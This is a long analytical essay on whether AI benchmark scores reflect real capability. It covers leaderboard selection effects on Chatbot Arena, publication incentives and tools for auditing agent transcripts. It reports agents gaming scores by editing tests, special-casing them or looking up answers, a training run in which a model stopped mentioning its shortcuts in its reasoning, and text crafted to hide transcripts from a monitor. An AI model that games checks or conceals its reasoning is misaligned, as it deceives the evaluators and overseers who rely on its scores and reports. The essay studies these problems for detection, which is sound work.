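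The reasons for rejection are more informative than the totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more of the 95 tasks than Opus 4, but it wrote noticeably better code. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5, but METR judged its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Near the top of the table, then, scores were a poor guide to which model's code a maintainer would prefer.

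METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the style problems.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, is meant to grade AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched it in October 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1% for the model, the highest in its comparison. Models have plenty of room to improve on this benchmark, unlike on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark is too new to show whether acceptance by maintainers has been rising along with other scores.

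### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

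In the same article, METR gives a milder rating. It judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". At the pace METR reports, time horizons would have grown about tenfold over such a year. So judgment improved along with scores on checkable tasks, as it should if gains carry over. We can't tell whether it improved as fast, because a change in verbal rating can't be compared with a tenfold increase in hours. METR researcher Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks that require judgment will remain hard to establish.

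Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect success on long tasks to lag behind benchmark scores. It works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear. This could cause a lag even if nobody paid attention to leaderboards.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines work that the company's employees hand to agents. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did worse on these real tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the figures from OpenAI's study. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference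 (running a trained model).

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would put the time horizon for this work at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If the time horizon for real research tasks were growing as fast as the one for METR's tasks, it would be about 11 months behind. This comparison is crude because the models and the ways of timing the tasks may differ. A single measurement also can't show how fast performance is improving. OpenAI could settle much of the question by repeating the measurement on similar work every few months.

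The difference between 79% and 25% also makes it doubtful that one number can describe how useful an agent is in research. A laboratory could rely on an agent for much of the work of watching its training runs overnight, but would still want an engineer to make its inference code faster.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research can depend on benchmark scores. OpenAI includes an index, OpenAI ECI, among its measures of research output. It appears from its name to be a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If so, training models towards those benchmarks would raise the index and make the research look more productive than it was.

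METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much AI has sped up research at the company. Newsroom America reports that METR found a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Such an estimate could be too high if it relied on benchmarks, because gains in models' scores might overstate how much faster research was going, and a high score might overstate how much research an agent could do. An assessor can reduce both errors by looking at what work staff delegate to agents and how that work turns out.

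Readers can do little to check how much either error could affect METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

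## Do publication, money and adoption follow the score?

Critics of benchmarks say that high scores bring researchers publications and grants, and bring companies investors and customers. That would do little harm if the highest scorers also built the most useful agents. To show that the rewards are misplaced, critics need cases in which a score overstates what a method or model can do and is rewarded anyway.

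Companies work hard to rank high on leaderboards. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models that was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. Most requests are short, so a rating is weak evidence of how well a model handles long tasks, but the Arena shows what companies do when a ranking matters to them.

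### Publishing only the best result

A company could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names and release only the one that did best in the votes. The Arena published ratings only for publicly available models, so outsiders never saw the other results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such private versions by sampling contests on the site from January to March 2025. It found 27 from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, and none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena and so had a stake in the result.

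Testing many versions raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good. Suppose that n versions share the same true rating, and that each measured rating differs from it by a chance error with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest of the n ratings exceeds the true one by

σ × ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of an error below x standard deviations. Any of the n versions can come first, which gives the factor n, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which gives the power. For ten versions the integral is about 1.54.

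Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ was about 11 points.

| Equally good versions | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |
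| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points |

A 17-point advantage is small, since it means winning 52.4% of contests instead of 50%. But the leading models' scores are so close that four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the copies was within the margin of error. This is correct, because two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose which rating to publish can benefit from such chance differences.

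LMArena estimated the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point estimate is plausible, because it implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and more votes make a rating more precise. But the gain could take a long time to disappear. If old and new votes count equally, a model with 3,000 votes from before its release still has 60% of its undeserved gain after 2,000 new votes, and removing 90% of the gain would take 27,000 new votes.

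Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, which produced much larger gains. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a company could gain 100 points from ten versions only if their ratings had a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the chance error in the experiment with identical copies.

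### Better at what?

Private testing can also find a version of a model that voters actually like more. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly ahead on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the two had been equally good, a gap that large would have arisen by chance only about 3% of the time. LMArena considers this use of private testing a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

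Rewarding a high rank on Chatbot Arena is a benefit only if voters prefer the answers that are most useful elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that answers with bulleted lists or of a particular length tend to do better there. Meta took second place with a special version of Llama 4 but released a different model to the public. The Arena's operators said, in a statement Willison quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

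Singh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn what Arena voters like without improving in general. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, where an AI model judges answers to 500 requests from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
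|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the share of contests won but did not help on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the gain carries over, because practice at answering chat requests should not teach a model many new facts. A different set of chat requests, or a long task, would have been a better test.

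If training on Arena data helps, the companies with the most data have an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Old data is useful partly because some requests recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests from the previous month appeared again word for word.

LMArena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models and gave its own of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 9% covers only models whose developers publish details such as training data or code as well as the weights. Adding the other open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way, and the best models often come from the largest companies.

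The operators changed some of the rules soon afterwards. In a policy published in May, LMArena (2025) promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard and to list retired models publicly. The policy also lets every developer test several versions before release. If a company tests more than ten at once, LMArena labels its model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. A company that tests exactly ten therefore avoids the label, although its rating would be 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit developers to about three versions at a time and to publish every result, but the May policy included neither change.

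### Papers and citations

In the 1980s, DARPA ran its speech recognition programme as contests and gave the grant to the winner, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). All the competitors had to share their methods. In 1987 a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, and a year later it won easily. Such statistical models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". In this case, paying for scores brought a neglected method back into use, which is the opposite of what Lotfi and colleagues fear.

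Koch and Peterson argue, based on interviews, archives and publication data, that the practice later narrowed the field. In their account, record scores replaced theoretical novelty as the main requirement for acceptance at the leading conferences, though a record did not guarantee acceptance. The safest career choice for a researcher was then to make a small improvement to the method that held the current record. After a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other methods stayed flat. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, adds that the focus on scores and the rise of neural networks reinforced each other. Neural networks were unusually good at raising accuracy, and because they are hard to explain, reviewers had less besides accuracy to judge them by.

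A record score has not always been necessary for publication, however. Lotfi and colleagues write that the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to spot the fakes, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

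For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from ten years later. They labelled every sentence in the main sections by the qualities it presented as good. These qualities included performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and novelty in 77%. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of the labels, although agreement was only moderate after adjusting for chance.

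These numbers show what successful authors advertise, but not whether advertising performance made their papers successful, because Birhane and colleagues did not read any little-cited papers for comparison. If 96% of those also advertised performance, advertising it would not help explain why some papers attract more citations than others.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked at which datasets researchers used in 26,691 papers across 133 areas of machine learning. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

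G = n / (n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets in an area, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. In 2020 the median area had a G of 0.60, the same as an area with five datasets used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. Adjusted for the size and age of each area, G rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

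Researchers also borrowed datasets built for other purposes. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used data collected for that purpose. This would make sense if results on famous datasets counted for more than results on suitable ones. But Koch and colleagues note that large datasets are expensive to build and that researchers need shared datasets to compare results, so they might concentrate on a few even if nobody rewarded record scores. Their data also ends in 2020, before today's agents existed.

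The most direct measurement covers a single conference, ICLR, a leading one in machine learning. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, trained simple programs to predict which of 427 papers ICLR had accepted in 2017. The best program was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always predicting rejection. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points without information on whether the abstract contained the phrase "state of the art", and by 5.4 points without information on whether the paper had an appendix.

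This is very weak evidence that records help a paper. The test set was about a twentieth of the papers, so 3.5 points is roughly one paper. The drop also does not show whether papers with the phrase were accepted more or less often. Authors can also write "state of the art" without holding a record.

Kang and colleagues also compared reviewers' overall recommendations with their ratings of specific qualities at another conference, ACL 2017. The correlation was 0.59 for the amount of work in a paper and 0.42 for clarity, but only 0.15 for how well the paper compared its results with earlier ones and 0.01 for soundness. If these numbers are typical, reviewers did little to reward fair comparisons, which may help explain why so many gains in recommender systems and metric learning disappeared when other researchers retested them.

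Chance also limits how far a record score, or any other quality, can determine acceptance. In 2014, a major conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about more than a quarter of those papers. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained language models to predict decisions from anonymous papers and found only a limited signal in the text. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that reviewers' ratings hardly predicted how often a paper was cited, after controlling for whether the conference had accepted it.

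None of these studies isolates the effect of a record score. A study could do so by comparing submissions that narrowly beat the previous best score with those that narrowly missed it. The methods would be about equally good, so a large difference in acceptance rates would show that reviewers were rewarding the record itself.

### Investors and customers

The current evidence on money is anecdotal. Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena ratings, but he did not name an investment that depended on one. OpenBlock Labs told its investors that second place on Terminal-Bench had helped it sell its agent, though this is the company's own claim. These accounts make it likely that a high ranking has some value, but they do not show how much, or whether worse products took business from better ones.

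Some evidence also suggests that customers judge models by their own experience. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Willison's favourite model for everyday work, ranked 20th on the Arena. But it ranked first that month on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models from different companies. OpenRouter's users had put 1.21 trillion tokens through the model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested using OpenRouter's figures as a ranking, because its customers have real work to do and lose out if they choose badly.

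Price affects that ranking, and several of the most-used models were cheap or free. Willison pointed out that one very large customer could also change the order by switching models. The example doesn't show that buyers ignore leaderboards, because developers may have chosen Claude for its scores on coding tests. Even a careful buyer might try only the top few models on a leaderboard and miss a useful one further down.

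Corrections to benchmarks offer a better way to measure how much rank affects sales and usage. When Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks were repaired, some unchanged agents moved by as many as three places. If their sales or usage moved with their rank, customers must have been responding to the rank itself; otherwise, they were probably relying on something else.

### Rewards for criticism

Researchers can also build a reputation by criticizing benchmarks, so the field does not reward scores alone. A study of dataset concentration by Koch and colleagues won a best paper award in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the same conference in 2025, and Lotfi and colleagues published a critique of benchmark culture at ICML, another leading conference,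 in 2026.

However, the award came from a conference track reserved for datasets and benchmarks, so the paper did not have to compete with new methods that set records. Such tracks show that organisers can create other rewards, but they do not help researchers whose new methods are good at long tasks and score badly on short ones. Those researchers still have to convince the reviewers of methods papers.

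Laboratories also stop using tests that are no longer useful, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This limits how long a company can benefit from memorised answers or from tricks that work on only one benchmark. But Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language model benchmarks which found that researchers usually build a new benchmark when models approach the maximum score on the old one. If the new benchmark also consists of short tasks, the same kind of method will score best.

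### When agents choose what to keep

AI agents now run some experiments themselves, and they can use a score to choose which ideas to keep, without any reviewer, investor or customer. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In each task, the agent started with a working but deliberately poor program, then repeatedly changed it, ran an automatic grader and decided what to do next.

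The agents were good at raising the score but rarely invented new approaches. Li and colleagues used language models to judge the novelty of each model's best solution to each task. Of the 252 solutions, three qualified as new approaches, and the rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques. Agents that kept notes from earlier attempts usually did better, but the notes could also pass on a wrong conclusion or keep an agent working on an idea that had stopped improving.

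This cannot all be attributed to the score. A familiar technique is often the best way to improve a poor program, and the experiment had no comparison group of agents that pursued a different goal. Human researchers given the same tasks and time limits may not produce new approaches much more often than the agents did.

Automation makes luck a bigger problem because an agent can try far more versions than a person. If every version of an agent would pass 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks on average, chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of at most √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The best of ten versions would score up to 2.8 points above that 80% on average, and the best of a hundred up to 4.5. An automated search could therefore appear to make steady progress for days without finding anything better than the version it started with.

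Running the winner again removes this bias, because luck in the new run is independent of luck in the first. It does not remove a gain that is specific to those 500 tasks. People who set up an automated search decide in advance how it chooses which versions to keep, so they could include some long tasks in that selection, though this would slow the search.

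## Can the field detect gaming?

Running a winning agent again exposes luck but not gaming, because an agent that looked up the answers once will probably look them up again. To catch gaming, evaluators can study what the agent did, or change the test so that gaming fails or becomes obvious.

### Reading transcripts

Evaluators can have an AI auditor read each transcript, as Cursor did. Terminal-Bench now does this for its leaderboard. Submitters must provide transcripts of all passing runs, an AI judge reads them, and submitters can dispute its findings. The maintainers plan to publish the judge so that companies can check their runs before submitting. This is fair to honest companies, but a dishonest one could revise its agent until the judge no longer flags it.

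Many other leaderboards publish no transcripts, so outsiders cannot audit them. NIST (2025) has urged evaluators to search their transcripts for cheating and share what they find.

A transcript can show an agent opening a web page that contains the solution, but it usually can't show that the model memorised the answer in training or that a submitter hid answers in the agent's program. Terminal-Bench checks automatically for altered settings but relies partly on its users to catch submitters who cheat.

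Even a complete transcript can leave it unclear whether an agent gamed the score or just made mistakes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies this with a small task in which an agent has to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can game the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. But an agent that got some quantities wrong by mistake would also score higher than it deserved.

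Kezendirane separated the two by replaying each run, undoing any suspicious action and checking whether the score fell. In one example, three runs each scored 100% with only half of the orders correct. Undoing the gaming cut two of the scores to 50%, while the third run was honest and had nothing to undo. Auditors of ordinary benchmarks seldom have a check this reliable for their verdicts.

Several auditors then judged 60 runs of a small Llama model. Of these, 14 contained an attempt at gaming and 35 were honest failures. The auditors saw the full record of each run and a summary of what each action had changed.

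| Auditor | Gaming caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions to look for | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, with no AI model | 14 | 1 |

The small auditor caught more gaming with different instructions but raised many more false alarms. Gemini, the stronger model, balanced the two better, although 14 cases are too few to measure its advantage precisely. The rules did best because they described exactly the two kinds of gaming Kezendirane was looking for.

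Rules cannot catch gaming that nobody anticipated, and in one test the stronger auditor, Gemini, missed it too. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs in which an agent added orders that were not part of the job. An agent that has finished two of its four orders can add two easy ones, complete them and raise its score from 50% to 67%. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it, although its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The Llama auditor flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, so an evaluator who read only its verdicts would have trusted it, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

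### How often the auditors are right

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public collections of gaming and honest responses into a benchmark for auditors and tested six models on about 5,000 examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest responses, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of them.

Whether 2.2% is low enough depends on how common gaming is. Suppose that a share r of runs involve gaming, and that an auditor catches a share h of those and wrongly flags a share f of the honest runs. The share of its flags that are correct is then

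r h / (r h + (1 − r) f).

When gaming is rare, many flags can be wrong, so people have to check the flagged runs before anyone can report a rate. Stein and colleagues did this in their audit of Cybench, where 3.4% of runs involved gaming. At that rate, if an auditor flags 90% of runs with gaming (h) and 2.2% of runs without it (f), only 59% of its flags are correct. With GPT-5 Nano's false-alarm rate, the figure would be 8%. But if 63% of runs involve gaming, as Cursor found among the successes of Opus 4.8, 99% of the first auditor's flags are correct.

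Auditors also do worse on transcripts of agents using tools over many turns. Quan and colleagues included two collections of such transcripts in their tests. The four strongest models they could test on every collection were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others, and caught a much smaller share of the gaming. The collections differ in other ways, so transcript length may not be the cause.

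Gaming could be even harder to detect on long tasks. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, while METR allowed Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run in its comparison of harnesses. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, one of the two multi-turn collections. TRACE has 517 transcripts generated by Claude Opus 4.5, about half of which contain gaming. The three software engineers who reviewed the transcripts did not always agree on which ones contained it.

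GPT-5.2 scored 45% on TRACE when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it read several together, probably because it could compare suspect runs with honest ones. Deshpande and colleagues call this score a detection rate, but false alarms also lower it, so it is not the share of gaming that the model caught. Models had the most trouble when they had to understand the purpose of the code, not just its form, to recognise the gaming.

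Quan and colleagues also trained a small model as an auditor. It rated a randomly chosen gaming response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 99.7% of the time on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but only 44.5% of the time on multiple-choice examples. The second result is worse than guessing and worse than the model did before the training. An auditor's accuracy on its own benchmark may therefore carry over to other tasks no better than an agent's score does.

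### Searching many transcripts at once

Some gaming is easier to recognise across runs. An odd file of notes in one run might mean nothing, but 110 of ForgeCode's 364 passing transcripts on Terminal-Bench mentioned such a file, which pointed to something in the harness. Stein and colleagues built the system behind their audits, Meerkat, to find patterns of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar transcripts have similar lists.
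2. It groups similar transcripts into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones.
3. It gives an AI agent the transcripts, the clusters and a plain-language description of the forbidden behaviour. The agent can pass quickly over clusters of ordinary runs and compare the transcripts in suspicious ones.
4. The agent gives every transcript a suspicion score, lists the groups of transcripts that together show a violation, and judges whether the whole collection contains one.

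Meerkat is barely better than simpler methods at detecting gaming. Stein and colleagues hid a few gaming transcripts in collections of 10 to 100 and measured how close to the top each method ranked them. They made 20 comparisons with different datasets, collection sizes and models. Meerkat beat a model that read each transcript separately in 12 of them, but beat the best of the simpler methods in only 10. When the methods had to decide whether a collection contained any gaming, Meerkat lost to the best simpler method in 17 of 20 comparisons. Beating the best simpler method is a demanding standard, since nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

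Meerkat is more useful when no single transcript reveals the problem, for example when a criminal splits a request for ransomware into innocent-looking parts. In one test with such requests, it had an average precision of 0.84, compared with 0.13 for reading each transcript separately. (Average precision is 1 when every guilty transcript ranks above every innocent one.)

A single low-compute search that finds no gaming is weak evidence that none occurred. In one hard case, Meerkat did better than chance in one of ten attempts at its lowest reasoning setting. With about 13 times as much reasoning, it did so in five of ten.

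An adversary can also hide from Meerkat. Stein and colleagues added 250 tokens of text to each transcript Meerkat was meant to catch, choosing the text to scatter those transcripts among different clusters. This cut Meerkat's average precision from 0.10 to 0.01 on a hard set of cases. The attack requires knowing how the system represents transcripts, and they tried it only on split-up requests. But a company that submits an agent controls much of the text in its transcripts, so it could try something similar.

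### Closed conditions and private tasks

Rerunning a benchmark with access to the answers blocked, as Cursor did, measures how much of the score depended on that access, without anyone having to decide whether a particular web search was legitimate. But the rerun cannot remove answers the model has memorised, and it blocks only the routes to the answers that the evaluators thought of.

Clues can also remain in the test environment. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but its machine had a newer copy of jq in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and started searching for the solution. Jain warns that models which realise they are being tested may change their behaviour in subtler ways that closing off the answers cannot prevent. A model that behaves well only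 in tests would pass both an audit and a closed rerun.

Private tasks have no published answers, so agents can keep the web access they would have in real work. But outsiders cannot inspect private tasks, so they have to trust the owner, who may also sell one of the models being compared. Evaluators who test a rented model must also send it the tasks and trust its developer not to train on them.

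New tasks can also give a false impression of progress. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 criticises the practice of removing every task that a current model solves. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task and its failures are pure luck. It scores 0% on the tasks that remain after this filtering, but it would score 70% on them on a second attempt, and so would an equally able model. Real failures are not pure luck, as shash42 acknowledges, so the false gain would be smaller.

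### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) doesn't need an auditor to detect gaming. The researchers altered tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any contradiction. An agent that passes has therefore almost certainly gamed the test. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task if the original human repair still passed its tests.

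In one version, they changed a single expected value in each SWE-bench task. The models' pass rates, which here are rates of gaming, were as follows:

| Model | Impossible SWE-bench tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the required result. A few created objects that test as equal to any value. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the same way. These models are all from 2025, so the rates do not apply to current models.

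The rates depend on the instructions as well as the model. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% when told to pass all the tests but only 1% under the strict instructions. On SWE-bench, loosening the instructions raised its rate less, from 54% to 66%.

These rates do not measure how much gaming inflates ordinary scores. An agent that games tasks it cannot solve honestly may not game those it can, and Gui found that models seldom searched for answers on easier problems. A pass also does not quite prove gaming. When the researchers hid the tests, almost no agent passed, but most of those that did seemed to have written code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests.

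Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance and stopped the editing, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test.

Impossible tasks are also a good way to test AI auditors, because the evaluator knows that nearly every pass is gaming. The auditors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the repairs mostly take an engineer less than an hour.

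### When the reasoning leaves out the gaming

Auditors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, because the model may openly discuss taking a shortcut. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows how this evidence can become misleading. Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

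During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, as measured by a 61% fall in its use of words associated with gaming. But signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of gaming that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of gamed solutions also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Gamed solutions that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that gaming had fallen by more than half.

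In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Researchers can look for unmentioned gaming in other ways. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning a model needs to reach an answer, since using a loophole should take less effort than solving the problem. The method worked on mathematics and coding tasks and also helped the researchers find loopholes they had not known about. But a low measurement could mean that the model finds the problem easy.

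### Training and grading on the same signals

A single pass or fail after hundreds of steps gives little information about what an agent did well or badly. Chen and colleagues found that researchers therefore grade intermediate steps, both when they train agents for long tasks and when they evaluate them. If both kinds of grading rest on the same mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress, the evaluation will miss faults that the training caused.

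For example, a grader might give credit for writing a plan and for running the tests after every edit. Training with this grader teaches an agent to do both, whether or not they help it finish the project. An evaluator who counts the same steps will then report an improvement.

In the earlier example, a method gained 5 points on a test, but only 1 point was expected to carry over. On a second test with unrelated quirks, the expected gain is therefore 1 point. If the two tests' quirks are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain on the second test is 1 + 4ρ points. That is 3 points when ρ = 0.5 and all 5 when ρ = 1, although the expected gain on tests with unrelated quirks is still only 1 point.

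Chen and colleagues list this shared bias as an open problem, and nobody yet knows how large it is. Evaluators can reduce it by judging finished work with a method not used in training, such as asking maintainers whether they would accept the work. They should also keep their auditors out of training, since a model trained against an auditor may learn to satisfy the auditor without gaming any less.

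### From a run to a field

These checks look for gaming in particular runs, and tools such as BenchJack look for flaws that would allow it. None of them can show that a research field has kept the wrong methods, because a method that helps only on short tasks can win on benchmarks without any gaming.

PostTrainBench, a benchmark of AI research ability, gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train small models to do better at particular tasks. It is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. According to shash42, the two best agents usually trained the small models on reasoning written by stronger ones. This breaks no rule, so an auditor would have no reason to flag it. But the same method could not improve the strongest model, which has no stronger model to learn from. Researchers who judged methods by this benchmark could therefore draw the wrong conclusion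 even if no one cheated.

To find out whether the field keeps the wrong methods, researchers would have to compare the methods it kept with those it dropped. Routinely re-testing the kept methods on long tasks would show whether they help, but not whether a dropped method would have helped more. That comparison requires a record of the dropped methods, which researchers rarely publish.

Automated searches make such records easy to keep. AIDE², the system that rewrites AI research agents, rejected 92 versions in its main run. Researchers could run a sample of these on long tasks, each alongside the version it lost to. If the rejected versions did at least as well, that would be direct evidence that selection by score had discarded something useful.

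Detecting a 10-point difference would cost $96,000 with 400 runs of each group at $120 per run, as in the earlier estimate for re-tests. This assumes that the versions within a group are similar. If people had to grade the results, at an hour each, grading all 800 runs would take one reviewer nearly five months.

Such a study would cover only one search. To learn about the field, researchers could draw a random sample of published methods and re-test each on short and long tasks. At the earlier estimate of $192,000 per method for the long runs on a single model, a sample of 30 would cost about $5.8 million, which a large AI company could afford. Even with that sample, the estimated share of methods that do not help on long tasks could be off by about 18 percentage points.

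Publishing failed variants would cost much less, and it would let readers allow for the luck involved in picking the best of many attempts. The main drawbacks are that companies would reveal what they are working on and academics would spend time documenting failures that bring them little credit. Terminal-Bench's new rule does not reveal failed variants, because it covers only passing runs by the agents that companies choose to submit.
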